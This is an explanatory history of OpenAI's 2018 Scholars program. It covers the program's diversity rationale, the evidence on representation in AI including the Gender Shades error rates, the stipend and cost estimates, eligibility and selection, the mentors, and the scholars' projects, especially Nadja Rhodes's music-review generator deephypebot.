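# The OpenAI Scholars Program of 2018: Founding and Design

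## Why OpenAI started the program

OpenAI Scholars paid people from underrepresented groups to study deep learning full-time for three months. Each scholar had a mentor and finished by publishing an open-source project. OpenAI (2018) announced the program on 6 March in a post by Larissa Schiavo, who led the program, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI reported that more than 700 people applied for the eight places. The first class studied through that summer.

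OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, and it would not release ChatGPT for more than four years. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded it in 2015 with the stated mission of advancing digital intelligence in ways likely to benefit humanity as a whole. Its teams worked on robotics, generative models (programs that produce new text, images or sound similar to the examples they learned from) and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

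Much of this work used deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer does simple calculations with adjustable numbers and passes its results to the next. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times. The network learns to distinguish faces from the examples rather than from rules written by a person, and it tends to do badly on whatever the examples leave out.

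### Ways into the field

The traditional way into machine learning research was a doctorate, which takes about five years. By 2018 several technology companies also ran residencies, which were paid training posts, usually about a year long, for people who wanted to move into research.

OpenAI had its own route, OpenAI Fellows, a paid six-month apprenticeship. Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018*, described two months spent on a curriculum of key topics and a research proposal, followed by four months carrying out the proposal within an OpenAI team. That spring's Fellows had backgrounds in genetics, physics, software engineering and theoretical computer science. Applicants didn't need formal training in AI, but they had to show past projects or substantial self-study, and OpenAI gave priority to those who could join it full-time afterwards. All six members of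 the first class wrote or contributed to papers, according to Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, and OpenAI hired a number of them.

The Fellows program was partly a way to recruit. It was also small and meant for people who had already made some progress on their own.

### The reasons in the announcement

One of the two reasons Schiavo and Brockman gave for adding another program was to make the AI field more diverse. "Diversity is core to AI having a positive effect on the world," they wrote, and they called it necessary if future advanced systems were to benefit everyone. They hoped some scholars would join OpenAI, but their stated aim was to change the field at large, whereas the Fellows program favored likely hires. When the first class finished, OpenAI repeated that AI would benefit everyone only if the field had better representation. The call for the next class used the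 March wording again and reported that some scholars had joined OpenAI.

The other reason was practical, since Fellows and the residencies called for some machine learning experience and a commitment longer than three months. Schiavo and Brockman added that many people with families or other obligations could not simply move to the San Francisco Bay Area. The design of Scholars addressed these obstacles fairly directly, as the program was short, paid, remote and open to people who had never trained a neural network.

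Schiavo and Brockman did not name AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, as an aim of the program. The closest they came was the phrase about building advanced systems to benefit everyone, which they tied to diversity rather than to anything more technical.

At least one applicant's experience closely matches what the announcement said about the experience requirement. Nadja Rhodes, a software developer at Microsoft in Seattle, applied to Scholars after what she called "a series of disappointing rejections" from year-long residencies. Writing on her blog as iconix (2018), in *OpenAI Scholar*, she judged that the residencies "clearly require more existing ML experience than I currently have", and she hoped to use the summer as a stepping stone towards them. Her account does not address family obligations or the move to California, and Schiavo and Brockman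 did not estimate how many people either of those had kept out.

The practical reason explains why the program was short and remote, but not why OpenAI reserved it for underrepresented groups, since a parent from any group might be unable to move to San Francisco for a year. Connecting the two reasons requires the further claim that the usual routes shut out some groups more than others.

Schiavo came nearest to making that claim in a September 2018 interview with the AI news outlet Synced. *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* paraphrases her as suggesting that people of color are more likely to become engineers than to spend five years in a PhD program. Her directly quoted statement is milder, saying only that people from "a more traditional academic background" had dominated machine learning. Taken literally, the paraphrase is true of almost any group, because few people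 of any background get doctorates. The argument needs a comparison between groups, which the article doesn't provide, but it may still be right. If a doctorate is the main way into the field, and some groups are scarcer among doctoral students than among working programmers, then a program aimed at programmers will reach people who would otherwise be excluded.

Schiavo and Brockman called it a "common myth" that working in AI requires a PhD, and pointed out that many OpenAI employees had none. Much later figures loosely support them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 42% of the leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 held a doctorate, and the data suggest that the rest did not.

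### Who worked in AI in 2018

The announcement contains no figures on representation. Estimates at the time were rough, but they all showed that women were a small minority. Hanna Wallach, an AI researcher who cofounded the Women in Machine Learning conference, had estimated that women made up 13.5% of people working in machine learning. MIT Technology Review's *The AI World Will Listen to These Women in 2018* (2018) repeated that number in January 2018. The Canadian company Element AI estimated in August 2018 that 12% of AI researchers were women, then published a figure of 18% in April 2019, as reported in VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019). A 50% increase in eight months is more likely to reflect a change in what Element AI counted than a change in the field.

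The World Economic Forum gave a higher estimate for 2018, 22% women, based on the profiles of LinkedIn members who listed AI skills. *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a study from the AI Now Institute at New York University, gave several reasons to distrust that figure. LinkedIn members may not resemble the world's AI workers, people describe their own skills loosely, and the Forum inferred gender from first names, which works poorly across languages and leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. The study cited lower figures for research staff at Facebook (15% women) and Google (10%). By any of these estimates, women made up less than a quarter of the field.

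The evidence on race was thinner. West and colleagues could cite only whole-company figures, which include many employees who do no AI research. Black employees made up 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. The best-known number for the research community itself was one person's headcount. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who joined a Microsoft research group in 2017, had attended the 2016 meeting of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), the field's leading conference, and counted six Black people. In an interview published three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, MIT Technology Review's *We're in a diversity crisis* (2018), she recalled hearing an estimate of 8,500 for total attendance. Black in AI, which she later founded, gives 5,500. With either total, the share would have been about 1% or less even if Gebru had missed nine out of every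 ten Black attendees.

Gebru and Rediet Abebe, another computer scientist, founded Black in AI in 2017. It held its first workshop at NIPS that December. Beforehand, its organizers expected more than 200 Black AI researchers from 23 countries, and they were raising money because some of them could not easily pay for the trip. Some of the researchers missing from the 2016 meeting may therefore already have been working in the field but been unable to afford to attend or not been invited.

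The imbalance persisted in 2025, when women were 27.65% of the leading AI authors and inventors whom Stanford HAI counted in the United States. That figure and Wallach's 13.5% describe different populations, so they don't show that the share doubled. In the Stanford data, which go back to 2010, the ratio of men to women has stayed flat in almost every country.

### Whether it matters who builds AI

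Schiavo and Brockman asserted, without giving an argument, that AI would serve women and Black people badly because few of them were researchers in the field. Their scarcity does not show this by itself, but many people took a study published the month before as evidence for it.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products for labeling faces in photographs as male or female: one from Microsoft, one from IBM, and Face++, from a Chinese company. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use for this. In one that the US government had released, which was meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the subjects were lighter-skinned and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland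 and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were towards either the lighter or the darker end of the range of skin color. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another.

They then computed error rates for each combination of skin type and gender. The table shows the percentage of faces each product mislabeled.

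| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A buyer who saw only the last column might think any of the three products was good enough to use. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the collection but accounted for more than 60% of each product's mistakes.

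The African portraits were, on average, worse photographs. To check whether this explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were sharp, consistently lit and included both lighter and darker subjects. The pattern held, with Microsoft's product making no errors on men or on lighter-skinned women but mislabeling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. The researchers noted that skin color might not be the only cause, since it could go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the data used to build the products.

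The results help OpenAI's argument because they are good evidence that AI does not benefit everyone by default. Three companies with ample money and skill had sold products that worked almost perfectly for some people and failed a fifth to a third of the time for others, and none had published accuracy figures that would have warned customers.

The study is much weaker evidence about the people who built the products, because Buolamwini and Gebru did not examine them. They had no information on the makeup of the teams, and the companies did not disclose their training data. The paper comes closest to the question in its choice of Face++, a Chinese product. Earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to do better on faces from their own region, and the researchers wanted to see whether the same held for labeling gender. But their photos included no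 members of an Asian parliament, so they could not test whether Face++ did better on Asian faces. They did find that Face++ and an American product failed on darker-skinned women at nearly the same rate.

Buolamwini and Gebru proposed testing on balanced collections and publishing accuracy figures for each subgroup. A team of any composition could do both. A skeptic of OpenAI's claim could fairly reply that the fault lay in data and testing, and that improving them would fix it.

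Gebru argued that researchers who all come from similar backgrounds will overlook problems faced by most of the world. "When problems don't affect us, we don't think they're that important," she told MIT Technology Review. On this view, diversity matters more for choosing questions than for writing code. *Gender Shades* is consistent with this view, since two Black women ran the test that the vendors had either not run or not published. But it is a single case, and other researchers had already reported lower accuracy on women's faces.

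West and colleagues went further the following year, arguing that a skewed workforce and skewed products are two versions of one problem and that each reinforces the other. Their clearest example is a tool Amazon built to rank job applicants, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon had hired mostly men, and the tool learned to reproduce that preference from the company's hiring records. This explanation applies only when the training data record an employer's own decisions, so it would not explain bias in a face classifier. It also doesn't show that a more varied team of engineers would have built the Amazon tool differently. The engineers on the project found the bias and tried to remove it, but failed, and Amazon dropped the tool.

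This evidence supports the claim that a more varied field would probably notice some failures sooner. The announcement's stronger claim, that diversity is *necessary* for AI to benefit everyone, is harder to establish, partly because Schiavo and Brockman did not explain what they meant by "benefit". They could have meant that products should work equally well for everybody, or that everybody should get a fair share of the wealth that AI produces. Error rates on photographs have little to do with the second meaning.

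West and colleagues also argued that decades of effort to bring more people into the "pipeline" from school to industry had produced no substantial progress on diversity in AI, because the effort did not change pay, harassment or hiring practices inside companies. They reported that almost half of the women who go into technology eventually leave it, more than double the share of men. Even if its founders are right about diversity, a training program can affect who enters the field but can do very little about what happens to them afterwards. Schiavo and Brockman mentioned diversity and inclusion initiatives under way inside OpenAI but gave no details.

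## What was offered and how applicants were chosen

OpenAI planned for six to ten scholars and eventually took eight. It promised each of them a stipend of $7,500 a month from 4 June to 31 August 2018 and $25,000 of credits on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers over the internet. Training a sizeable neural network takes powerful chips, and without the credits someone learning at home would have had to buy them or pay for every experiment.

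Each scholar would also have a mentor, and the two would talk by video for at least an hour a week. All the scholars and mentors would share a chat group on Slack. The program was remote, but OpenAI offered desks in its San Francisco office to scholars who lived nearby.

In return, scholars had to study deep learning full-time, write a weekly blog post and complete an open-source project. OpenAI wanted the posts to cover what scholars had learned, which materials had helped and what questions had come up, and hoped readers would take up the subject too. It did not ask scholars to work on its own research or to take a job there afterwards.

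Synced put the workload at about 40 hours a week. Over 13 weeks, the stipend came to about $43 an hour, equivalent to $90,000 a year. An experienced engineer at a large technology company would probably have taken a pay cut to accept it. OpenAI did not mention health insurance.

### What the program cost

The stipend came to $22,500 per scholar, or $180,000 for all eight. Their cloud credits had a combined face value of $200,000, which brings the total to $380,000.

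The cost to OpenAI may have been much lower, because AWS may have donated the scholars' credits. AWS donated another $25,000 of credits to each community mentor (a mentor who did not work at OpenAI), but the announcement does not make clear whether OpenAI bought the scholars' credits. The total also leaves out staff time, however. An hour a week with each of eight scholars is at least 104 hours of mentoring over the summer, and reading 700 applications at ten minutes each would have taken about 117 hours more.

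US nonprofits report their finances each year on a public tax form called Form 990. OpenAI's 2018 form, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists the launch of the Fellows and Scholars programs among the year's accomplishments but gives no separate spending figure for either. The eight scholars' stipends made up about 0.35% of OpenAI's $51.5 million in expenses that year. OpenAI spent $30.6 million on cloud computing alone, more than 150 times the face value of the scholars' credits. Together, the stipends equaled about a third of the $541,667 that OpenAI paid its researcher John Schulman, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

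OpenAI reported no grants to individuals, so it must have entered the stipends under some other heading. The lines for recruiting ($130,894) and professional development ($103,861) are each too small to contain the full $180,000. Wages, at $12.2 million, or miscellaneous fees for services, at $450,858, seem more likely. The form's explanatory notes, in OpenAI's *Schedule O*, do not mention Scholars. The $380,000 is therefore an estimate from the published terms that cannot be checked against the tax filing.

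### Who could apply

Applicants had to belong to a group underrepresented in science and engineering, be authorized to work in the United States and live in a US time zone. They also had to be comfortable programming in Python, the usual language of machine learning, and able to follow two articles that OpenAI linked to, one on calculus and one on linear algebra. OpenAI accepted that some people would need to brush up.

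The layers of a neural network mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which is linear algebra. Calculus is used to work out how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the network's error, and this determines the direction of each adjustment during training. A scholar who understood neither subject could have run other people's programs but would have had trouble working out why one failed.

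OpenAI did not require a PhD or experience in machine learning, and it described the program as open to "all experience levels and backgrounds" within these rules.

The 2018 call for applicants did not list the groups that counted as underrepresented. Women would have qualified on any ordinary reading, but an applicant with a disability, for instance, had to guess whether they did. OpenAI (2019) invited people who felt they belonged to an unlisted underrepresented group to apply for the 2020 class and mention it, so it was willing to consider such cases individually by then.

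### The criteria and the calendar

OpenAI published three criteria for choosing among eligible applicants. The first was "impact on you", for which OpenAI asked why the money and mentoring would help a person achieve something otherwise out of reach. The second was self-motivation and communication, since scholars had to work hard for three months and inspire other people to learn. The third was technical skill, which OpenAI valued because someone with a stronger background could spend more of the summer on deep learning itself.

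Applications opened on 6 March and closed on 31 March. OpenAI reviewed them on a rolling basis from 14 March, contacting some applicants for follow-up and filling places as it went. It promised decisions by 16 April.

Rolling review favors people who hear of an opportunity early. Someone who applied on the last evening may have competed for fewer places than someone who applied in the first week, although OpenAI did not report when it filled them. This is a small drawback in a program meant for newcomers, who are less likely to know anyone at an AI laboratory and may hear about the program late.

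Nadja Rhodes, the Microsoft developer whom several residencies had rejected, applied in March. Writing as iconix, she recalled learning of her acceptance "by late April", which was probably after the promised date. She then had about five weeks to finish her work, arrange leave from her employer of five years, and review her mathematics. OpenAI's announcement gave Monday, 4 June, as the program's first day, but its later post about the class gave 1 June.

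More than 700 people applied in under four weeks, and OpenAI accepted about 1.1% of them. The following year, OpenAI reported 550 applicants for eight places in the second class, an acceptance rate of about 1.5%. Many people wanted a place, but it is harder to judge how strong the competition was, because OpenAI did not report how many applicants met the eligibility rules.

OpenAI reported that it had judged every application on "a standardized list of criteria for maximal fairness". It does not appear to have published that list or any scoring rubric. The list may have been just the three criteria in the announcement, or a detailed scoresheet. OpenAI also did not disclose how much each item counted or how many people read each application. Having reviewers use a common list is better than having each follow a hunch, but they can still disagree about how well an applicant meets the criteria.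 With nearly 90 applicants for every place, modest disagreements could have decided who got in.

### The first class

OpenAI (2018) introduced the eight scholars on 25 July, when they were more than halfway through the program. The backgrounds below come from its profiles of them.

| Scholar | Background |
|---|---|
| Christine Payne | Classical pianist with a physics degree from Princeton who had studied neuroscience and medicine at Stanford |
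| Dolapo Martins | Recent University of Maryland graduate, about to begin graduate study in computer science and linguistics |
| Hannah Davis | Musician and researcher who had created a program that turns literature into music |
| Holly Grimm | Navajo software developer and painter |
| Ifu Aniemeka | Software engineer from Chicago |
| Munashe Shumba | Former Google and Goldman Sachs employee, originally from Zimbabwe, who had just founded an AI company |
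| Nadja Rhodes | Software engineer at Microsoft |
| Sophia Arakelyan | Former ballerina and business journalist who had worked as a writer with AI startups |

Synced counted six women and no white men among the eight scholars. OpenAI's profiles refer to seven as "she" or "her" and one as "he", so one source is mistaken. By either count, women made up a far larger share of the class than of the field.

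Some scholars lived in San Francisco, but others were in Baltimore, New York and Seattle. At least a few might not have joined if OpenAI had required them to move.

OpenAI described the group both as "experienced software developers" and as newcomers to machine learning, but neither description fits everyone. Martins had only just graduated. Rhodes had worked on applying machine learning to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, and had taken two online courses. Arakelyan had completed machine learning projects, and Shumba's new company built AI systems for small and medium-sized businesses. Payne had taken a deep learning course from fast.ai, a teaching organization. Its co-founder Rachel Thomas told Bhutani that OpenAI chose Payne after the course, in *Interview with the Co-Founder and Researcher at fast.ai*.

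So at least half the class had some contact with machine learning before the summer. This is consistent with the announcement, in which OpenAI promised only that experience was unnecessary. Reviewers may not have favored experience, since people who had already tried machine learning were presumably more likely to apply. But a complete beginner reading the announcement in March could easily have overestimated their chances.

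### Choosing by need or by readiness

In the July post, OpenAI said it had selected people with "strong technical aptitude, interesting personal stories, and demonstrated self-starter initiative". Technical aptitude and initiative match two of the criteria from March. The list omits the first criterion from March, the difference the program would make to the applicant. Perhaps OpenAI looked for it in the personal stories, but someone can have an interesting story, such as an unusual career, without needing help with the next step.

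Rhodes's advice to future applicants fits the July version. In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, written as iconix (2018), she suggested that they highlight what made their personal story interesting and show their technical aptitude clearly. OpenAI's call for the second class dropped "impact on you" and put technical skills first.

The change matters because the people most likely to do well in a program are not always the ones who gain most from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program would raise a well-prepared applicant's chance of entering the field from 60% to 80%, and a less prepared applicant's from 10% to 50%. The less prepared applicant gains 40 percentage points instead of 20, and is therefore the better choice for changing who works in AI, which was OpenAI's stated aim, even though the well-prepared applicant would be the better choice if OpenAI wanted impressive graduates.

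The format still gave OpenAI a reason to choose well-prepared applicants. Scholars could count on only about an hour a week with a mentor and spent most of the rest of their time studying alone. Rhodes called the program "truly self-driven" and "quite unstructured". A person who got stuck every day would have had a miserable summer, and the program might have added much less than 40 points to their chances. A program with classes and daily help could have taken more risks on applicants, but it would have needed far more of the researchers' time.

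The two aims conflict less for applicants who lack time or money rather than ability. Rhodes seems to have been one of them. She could already program professionally and had begun studying on her own, but she had a full-time job and thought she had too little experience for a residency. The program's three paid months addressed both problems. OpenAI received more than 700 applications, so it could probably have filled all eight places with people in a similar position.

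It is hard to judge how much difference the program would make to an applicant. Reviewers can look at an applicant's code, but they can't observe what the applicant would have done without the program, so they have to rely on the applicant's own account. This favors people who write persuasively about themselves. That may be one reason OpenAI dropped the criterion, though it did not explain the decision. OpenAI also published nothing about the strong applicants it turned away, whose later careers would have been the best available evidence of what the eight scholars would have done without the program.

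### Who the rules left out

The requirement for US work authorization excluded most of the world's population. OpenAI did not explain the rule, though an obvious reason is the need to pay people legally. The time zone rule did not limit applicants to the United States, so someone with US work authorization could have applied from Toronto or Mexico City.

Full-time study was another barrier. Parents could work remotely instead of moving to California, but those without childcare would still have struggled to find 40 hours a week. Rhodes could take leave from her job, but someone with a less flexible employer would have had to resign for three months' pay, with no promise of a job afterward.

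The technical requirements also limited who could apply. Groups that are underrepresented in engineering are probably underrepresented among Python programmers too. The program could therefore help only people who had already overcome the obstacles in school and college.

The rule most open to objection on principle restricted the program to underrepresented groups. No one seems to have published an objection to OpenAI Scholars in particular, but the usual argument against such programs applies to it. Critics argue that help should go to people who face hardship, and that sex and race are poor measures of hardship. A white man who had grown up poor, taught himself to program and had two children to support could not have applied, while the program admitted graduates of Princeton and Brown.

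OpenAI's reply, so far as it gave one, was that AI needed better representation to benefit everyone. On that view, the rule was meant to change the makeup of the field, rather than to use group membership as a rough measure of need. Jobs open to everyone had not changed that makeup much. In *Diversity Crisis in AI, 2017 edition* (2017), fast.ai counted 44 men and three women at Google Brain, a Google deep learning team that was also over 70% white. A year earlier, Jeff Dean, a leader of Google's AI work, had expressed deep concern about the lack of diversity. fast.ai also complained that OpenAI did not publish such figures for its own staff.

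The reply is reasonable for the field as a whole, but it offers little to the self-taught father in the example. He could apply to OpenAI Fellows or to a residency, but he lacked the experience those programs called for. OpenAI could have answered much of the objection by adding one or two places for anyone who could show hardship. Each would have cost $47,500 if OpenAI paid full price for the cloud credits.

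## Mentors, self-study and final projects in the summer of 2018

Besides holding the weekly video call, mentors were to answer questions by chat or email. OpenAI also wanted them to help each scholar "design and execute a good project". Beginners need that help because they can't easily tell whether an idea will take a month or a year.

OpenAI recruited mentors from its own staff and from outside. It paired Payne with Karthik Narasimhan, Martins with Geoffrey Irving, and Arakelyan with Alec Radford. Rhodes worked with Natasha Jaques. Grimm (2018) thanked "my mentor, Christy Dennison from OpenAI" in *Training on Art Composition Attributes to Influence CycleGAN Art Generation*.

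Radford and Narasimhan co-wrote OpenAI's first GPT paper, which came out in June 2018, and Irving researched AI safety at OpenAI. The TWIML podcast's guest page, *Christy Dennison*, lists Dennison as a machine learning engineer at OpenAI. Jaques was a doctoral student at MIT, so she was probably one of the community mentors. Synced wrote that each scholar had an OpenAI researcher as a mentor, which seems to be a simplification.

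OpenAI did not explain how it matched scholars with mentors, but Rhodes and Jaques had interests in common. Rhodes wanted to generate writing about music in a particular style, and Jaques had recently co-written a paper on improving a sketch-drawing network with feedback from viewers' facial expressions.

Scholars could also get help from other people at OpenAI. Grimm thanked four more of them, including Brockman and Schiavo. Rhodes credited Schiavo with keeping the class on track. Rhodes lived outside San Francisco but visited the office a couple of times to meet people.

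### A different syllabus for each scholar

Each scholar in the first class wrote and followed their own syllabus, choosing the subjects, the readings and the order, rather than taking a common course. Rhodes concentrated on language. According to advice she later wrote under the name iconix, some of the other scholars concentrated on reinforcement learning, and some surveyed deep learning more broadly.

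The scholars' weekly blog posts were just as varied. By late July they had covered k-nearest neighbors, an old method that classifies something by finding the most similar known examples, without a neural network. They had also covered model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the results of its actions. Grimm trained a program to play the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Shumba summarized deep learning techniques for readers with no technical background.

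Rhodes planned to post every Friday and did so during the study weeks, except in weeks 7 and 8, when she posted a day late. Her posts describe what went wrong as well as what worked, so they show in some detail how one scholar used the summer.

### Rhodes's eight study weeks

Rhodes wanted to build a program that could write new commentary about a song when given some facts about it. *OpenAI Scholar, Week 1* (Rhodes, 2018) describes her first task, finding examples. She started with about 10,000 songs that had been popular over the previous five years on Hype Machine, a site that collects posts from music blogs. Through these songs she found about 80,000 links, which she filtered down to about 30,000 reviews averaging 132 words.

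Her first model was an n-gram model, which does not use a neural network. It counts which character follows each sequence of *n* characters in the training text, then writes by repeatedly picking a next character at random, in proportion to those counts. Rhodes illustrated this with the phrase "This is the remix." and *n* = 2. The letter "s" and a space are followed once by "i" and once by "t", so the model may repeat "is" and write "This is is is the remix."

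A larger *n* makes the output more sensible but also more likely to copy the training text. Trained on the reviews, the model produced gibberish with *n* = 1 and "Serene vocals swell over my words about the track below" with *n* = 8. This gave Rhodes a simple baseline that her later models should beat.

In weeks 2 and 3 she moved on to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words. She also wanted the network to take account of the song. She didn't trust the genre labels she had collected from the web, so in week 4 she used Spotify's "energy" score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high for fast, loud music. The network represented each word as 300 numbers, and she added the score as one more.

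Rhodes (2018) acknowledged in *Energy and V.A.E* that the resulting text was still garbled. The model's perplexity was 130, which means that predicting each next word was about as hard as guessing among 130 equally likely ones. Rhodes put the best models of the time at 40 to 70, although scores on different collections of text are not strictly comparable.

Rhodes spent the rest of week 4 on a sequence-to-sequence variational autoencoder, the kind of network she later used for her final project. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a list of numbers, and its decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from that list. "Variational" means that the encoder produces a range of likely values instead of one fixed list, so after training, a programmer can leave out the encoder, draw a new list at random from the range and have the decoder turn it into a new sentence. Rhodes's network could rebuild song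 titles but not whole reviews. It worked on the reviews after she split them into sentences.

The subject for week 5 was attention, a technique that lets a network weight the words of its input differently for each word of output. Without it, the decoder has to rely on a single compressed summary of the input. Rhodes spent most of the week on a contest to classify movie reviews by how positive they were, as she explained in *Not Enough Attention* (2018). Preparing the data and adapting an existing language model took far longer than she expected. Her entry ranked in the top half but did not use attention.

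By then she had noticed that she needed a week to understand each subject in outline and could apply it properly only the following week, but her syllabus allowed one week for both. She decided to accept the delay and stop feeling that she was "failing in some way every week".

Weeks 6 and 7 were about interpretability, the study of why a network produces a particular output. In *Interpreting with Attention and More*, Rhodes (2018) plotted a network's attention weights as it generated text. Jaques noticed that the heaviest weights seemed to fall on distinctive words. For example, after the network generated the name of the producer Joe Goddard, his surname kept a high weight for many words. Rhodes also tried LIME, a tool that hides some of the words in an input and measures how the prediction changes. She used it to investigate why her movie classifier had labeled "Not once does it come close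 to being exciting" as neutral.

The next week she built a small demonstration that let users adjust a sentence's compressed numbers and see how the decoded sentence changed. The 128 numbers were too many to adjust by hand, so she combined them into five controls. She could not say what any of the five represented, but many settings still gave coherent phrases.

That week she also looked critically at her data. She had used Hype Machine because she knew the site from college and, as a subscriber, could access its database. In *Interpreting Latent Space and Bias*, Rhodes (2018) found that it listed 97 tracks by the Chainsmokers, an electronic pop duo, and only 42 by the rapper Lil Uzi Vert, although the two had fairly similar records on the *Billboard* singles chart. Her models also tended to write "his" and to describe producers as based in Berlin or Los Angeles. She acknowledged that the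 comparison of two acts is anecdotal, but she suspected that her convenient source had left a lot out, which is the problem Buolamwini and Gebru had pointed to in collections of faces.

In week 8 Rhodes studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other, one producing samples and the other learning to tell them from real examples. She planned to use a variation on GANs to improve the sentences from her autoencoder, and the work led directly into her final project.

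### How deephypebot worked

On 3 August Rhodes, writing as iconix, proposed to build deephypebot in four weeks. The program would watch Twitter for mentions of songs and write comments about them.

By then she had cut the 80,000 links to about 20,000 posts by dropping dead links, posts in languages other than English, posts about several songs at once and songs that weren't on Spotify. Splitting the posts gave her about 104,500 sentences for training. She also replaced the genre labels she distrusted with Spotify's own, which were extremely specific ("vapor twitch", "stomp and holler"). After merging some of them, she had 130 labels, which occurred in 1,135 combinations (Rhodes, 2018, *Project Notes 1*).

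The text generator was an autoencoder like the one from week 4, except that its decoder received the song's genres along with the compressed sentence. The decoder could then learn during training which words tended to go with which genres.

This was not enough to produce good commentary, because music blogs also contain tour dates, promotion and requests to share things on social media. Rhodes separated these kinds of writing with topic modeling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that often occur together. In *Project Notes 2*, Rhodes (2018) settled on four topics and called the choice subjective. The model could then score any sentence by how much of each topic it contained, and she chose the mix that best matched the descriptive, "almost flowery" style she wanted.

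A second network, in two parts, steered the generator towards that mix. The first part learned to predict the mix of topics in a sentence from its compressed numbers and the song's genres, before the decoder had written anything. The second learned to produce numbers whose predicted mix matched the one Rhodes wanted. This method of controlling a generator's output without retraining it comes from *Latent Constraints* (2018), by Matt Hoffman, Jesse Engel and Adam Roberts.

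The remaining work was ordinary software engineering. Once a minute, a program checked the bot's Twitter timeline for new tweets, picked out any song title and artist, and looked up the genres on Spotify. The networks wrote several comments, which went into a spreadsheet, and Rhodes chose the best ones to post, so readers could not tell how often the bot wrote nonsense.

In mid-August, after a conversation with a friend, Rhodes worried about whether better text generators would also mean fake restaurant reviews, fake news and automated trolls. She wrote that she was still grappling with the question.

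According to the proposal, Jaques helped Rhodes choose between network designs, understand topic modeling, and find out why models weren't training properly. She also put Rhodes in touch with Engel, one of the inventors of the steering method, so that Rhodes could ask about it. In her closing post, *deephypebot*, Rhodes (2018) also thanked Jaques for proofreading the blog and explaining concepts at a whiteboard. Jaques probably gave more than the minimum of an hour a week, since all this would be hard to fit into that time.

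In the first week, Rhodes chose to work in PyTorch, a programming toolkit from Facebook, because she expected it to make faulty models easier to fix. She knew that she might get less help from Jaques, who used Google's rival toolkit, TensorFlow.

### Other projects and Demo Day

OpenAI reported that all eight scholars completed a final project. At least two had changed direction since July. Payne had been using simulated soccer to study how teammates communicate, but her final project was Clara, a network that composes piano music and duets for violin and piano. She created the public repository for its code, *musical-neural-net* (2018), under the name mcleavey on 24 August, a week before the program ended, though she may have started the work earlier. She told Bhutani that Clara was her Scholars project but did not explain the change.

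Clara is an LSTM that predicts the next note much as Rhodes's early models predicted the next word. In FloydHub's interview *Generating Classical Music with Neural Networks*, Payne said much of her work had gone into finding a good way to write music as text. She first treated every combination of notes that begin together as a single word, which gave a vocabulary of about 60,000. When she entered the opening of a Mozart sonata, the network reproduced the rest because it had memorized the piece.

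Her next version used separate symbols for starting a note, ending a note and waiting. It did much better with unfamiliar openings but was worse at giving a piece long-term structure.

Rests caused another problem. In the first version, no new note began in about 40% of the time steps, so a network could be right that often by always predicting a rest. Payne replaced the symbol for a rest with a count of the notes in the previous ten steps, so the network had to keep track of the music to predict rests correctly.

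Grimm had planned to use reinforcement learning to make art, but her final project used CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of picture into another, such as apples into oranges. She took a network that could already recognize objects in photographs and trained it further on 500 artworks labeled for eight attributes, including contrast, repetition and color harmony. While CycleGAN trains, the user sets a target for each attribute. Grimm's network measures how far each new picture is from the targets, and training reduces that distance along with CycleGAN's usual errors.

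Grimm's paper, written for a workshop at that year's NIPS conference, shows apples with high and low contrast, texture and repetition. It contains no numerical test of how reliably the pictures met their targets. She was most surprised that some of the pictures looked like paintings.

The scholars presented their work at a Demo Day in OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 September, nearly three weeks after the program ended. Anyone could sign up to attend. Rhodes presented deephypebot. Photographs that OpenAI published in October show Grimm presenting her network and Aniemeka presenting an "Intuitive Physics Network". In AI research, intuitive physics usually means predicting how everyday objects will behave, such as whether a stack of blocks will fall.

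### The costs of so much freedom

Rhodes published her advice to future applicants in October and called the program "definitely a worthwhile summer for me". She valued the mentoring most, along with the time to study and the chance to spend a whole summer on one dataset. A friend doing a PhD in bioscience compared the program to a lab rotation, the trial period in a research group that many doctoral students do in their first year. Rhodes may have been polite because she was writing under her own name about a laboratory that had just paid her, but she also listed several faults, most of them related to the lack of structure.

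Rhodes reported that nearly every scholar in her class wrote an overambitious syllabus. This is hard to avoid when beginners plan their own course, since they don't yet know how long each subject takes. She thought it did limited harm because scholars could revise their plans as they went. Her own experience seems to support this, since she had difficulties in week 5 and fell about a week behind but still finished a working project.

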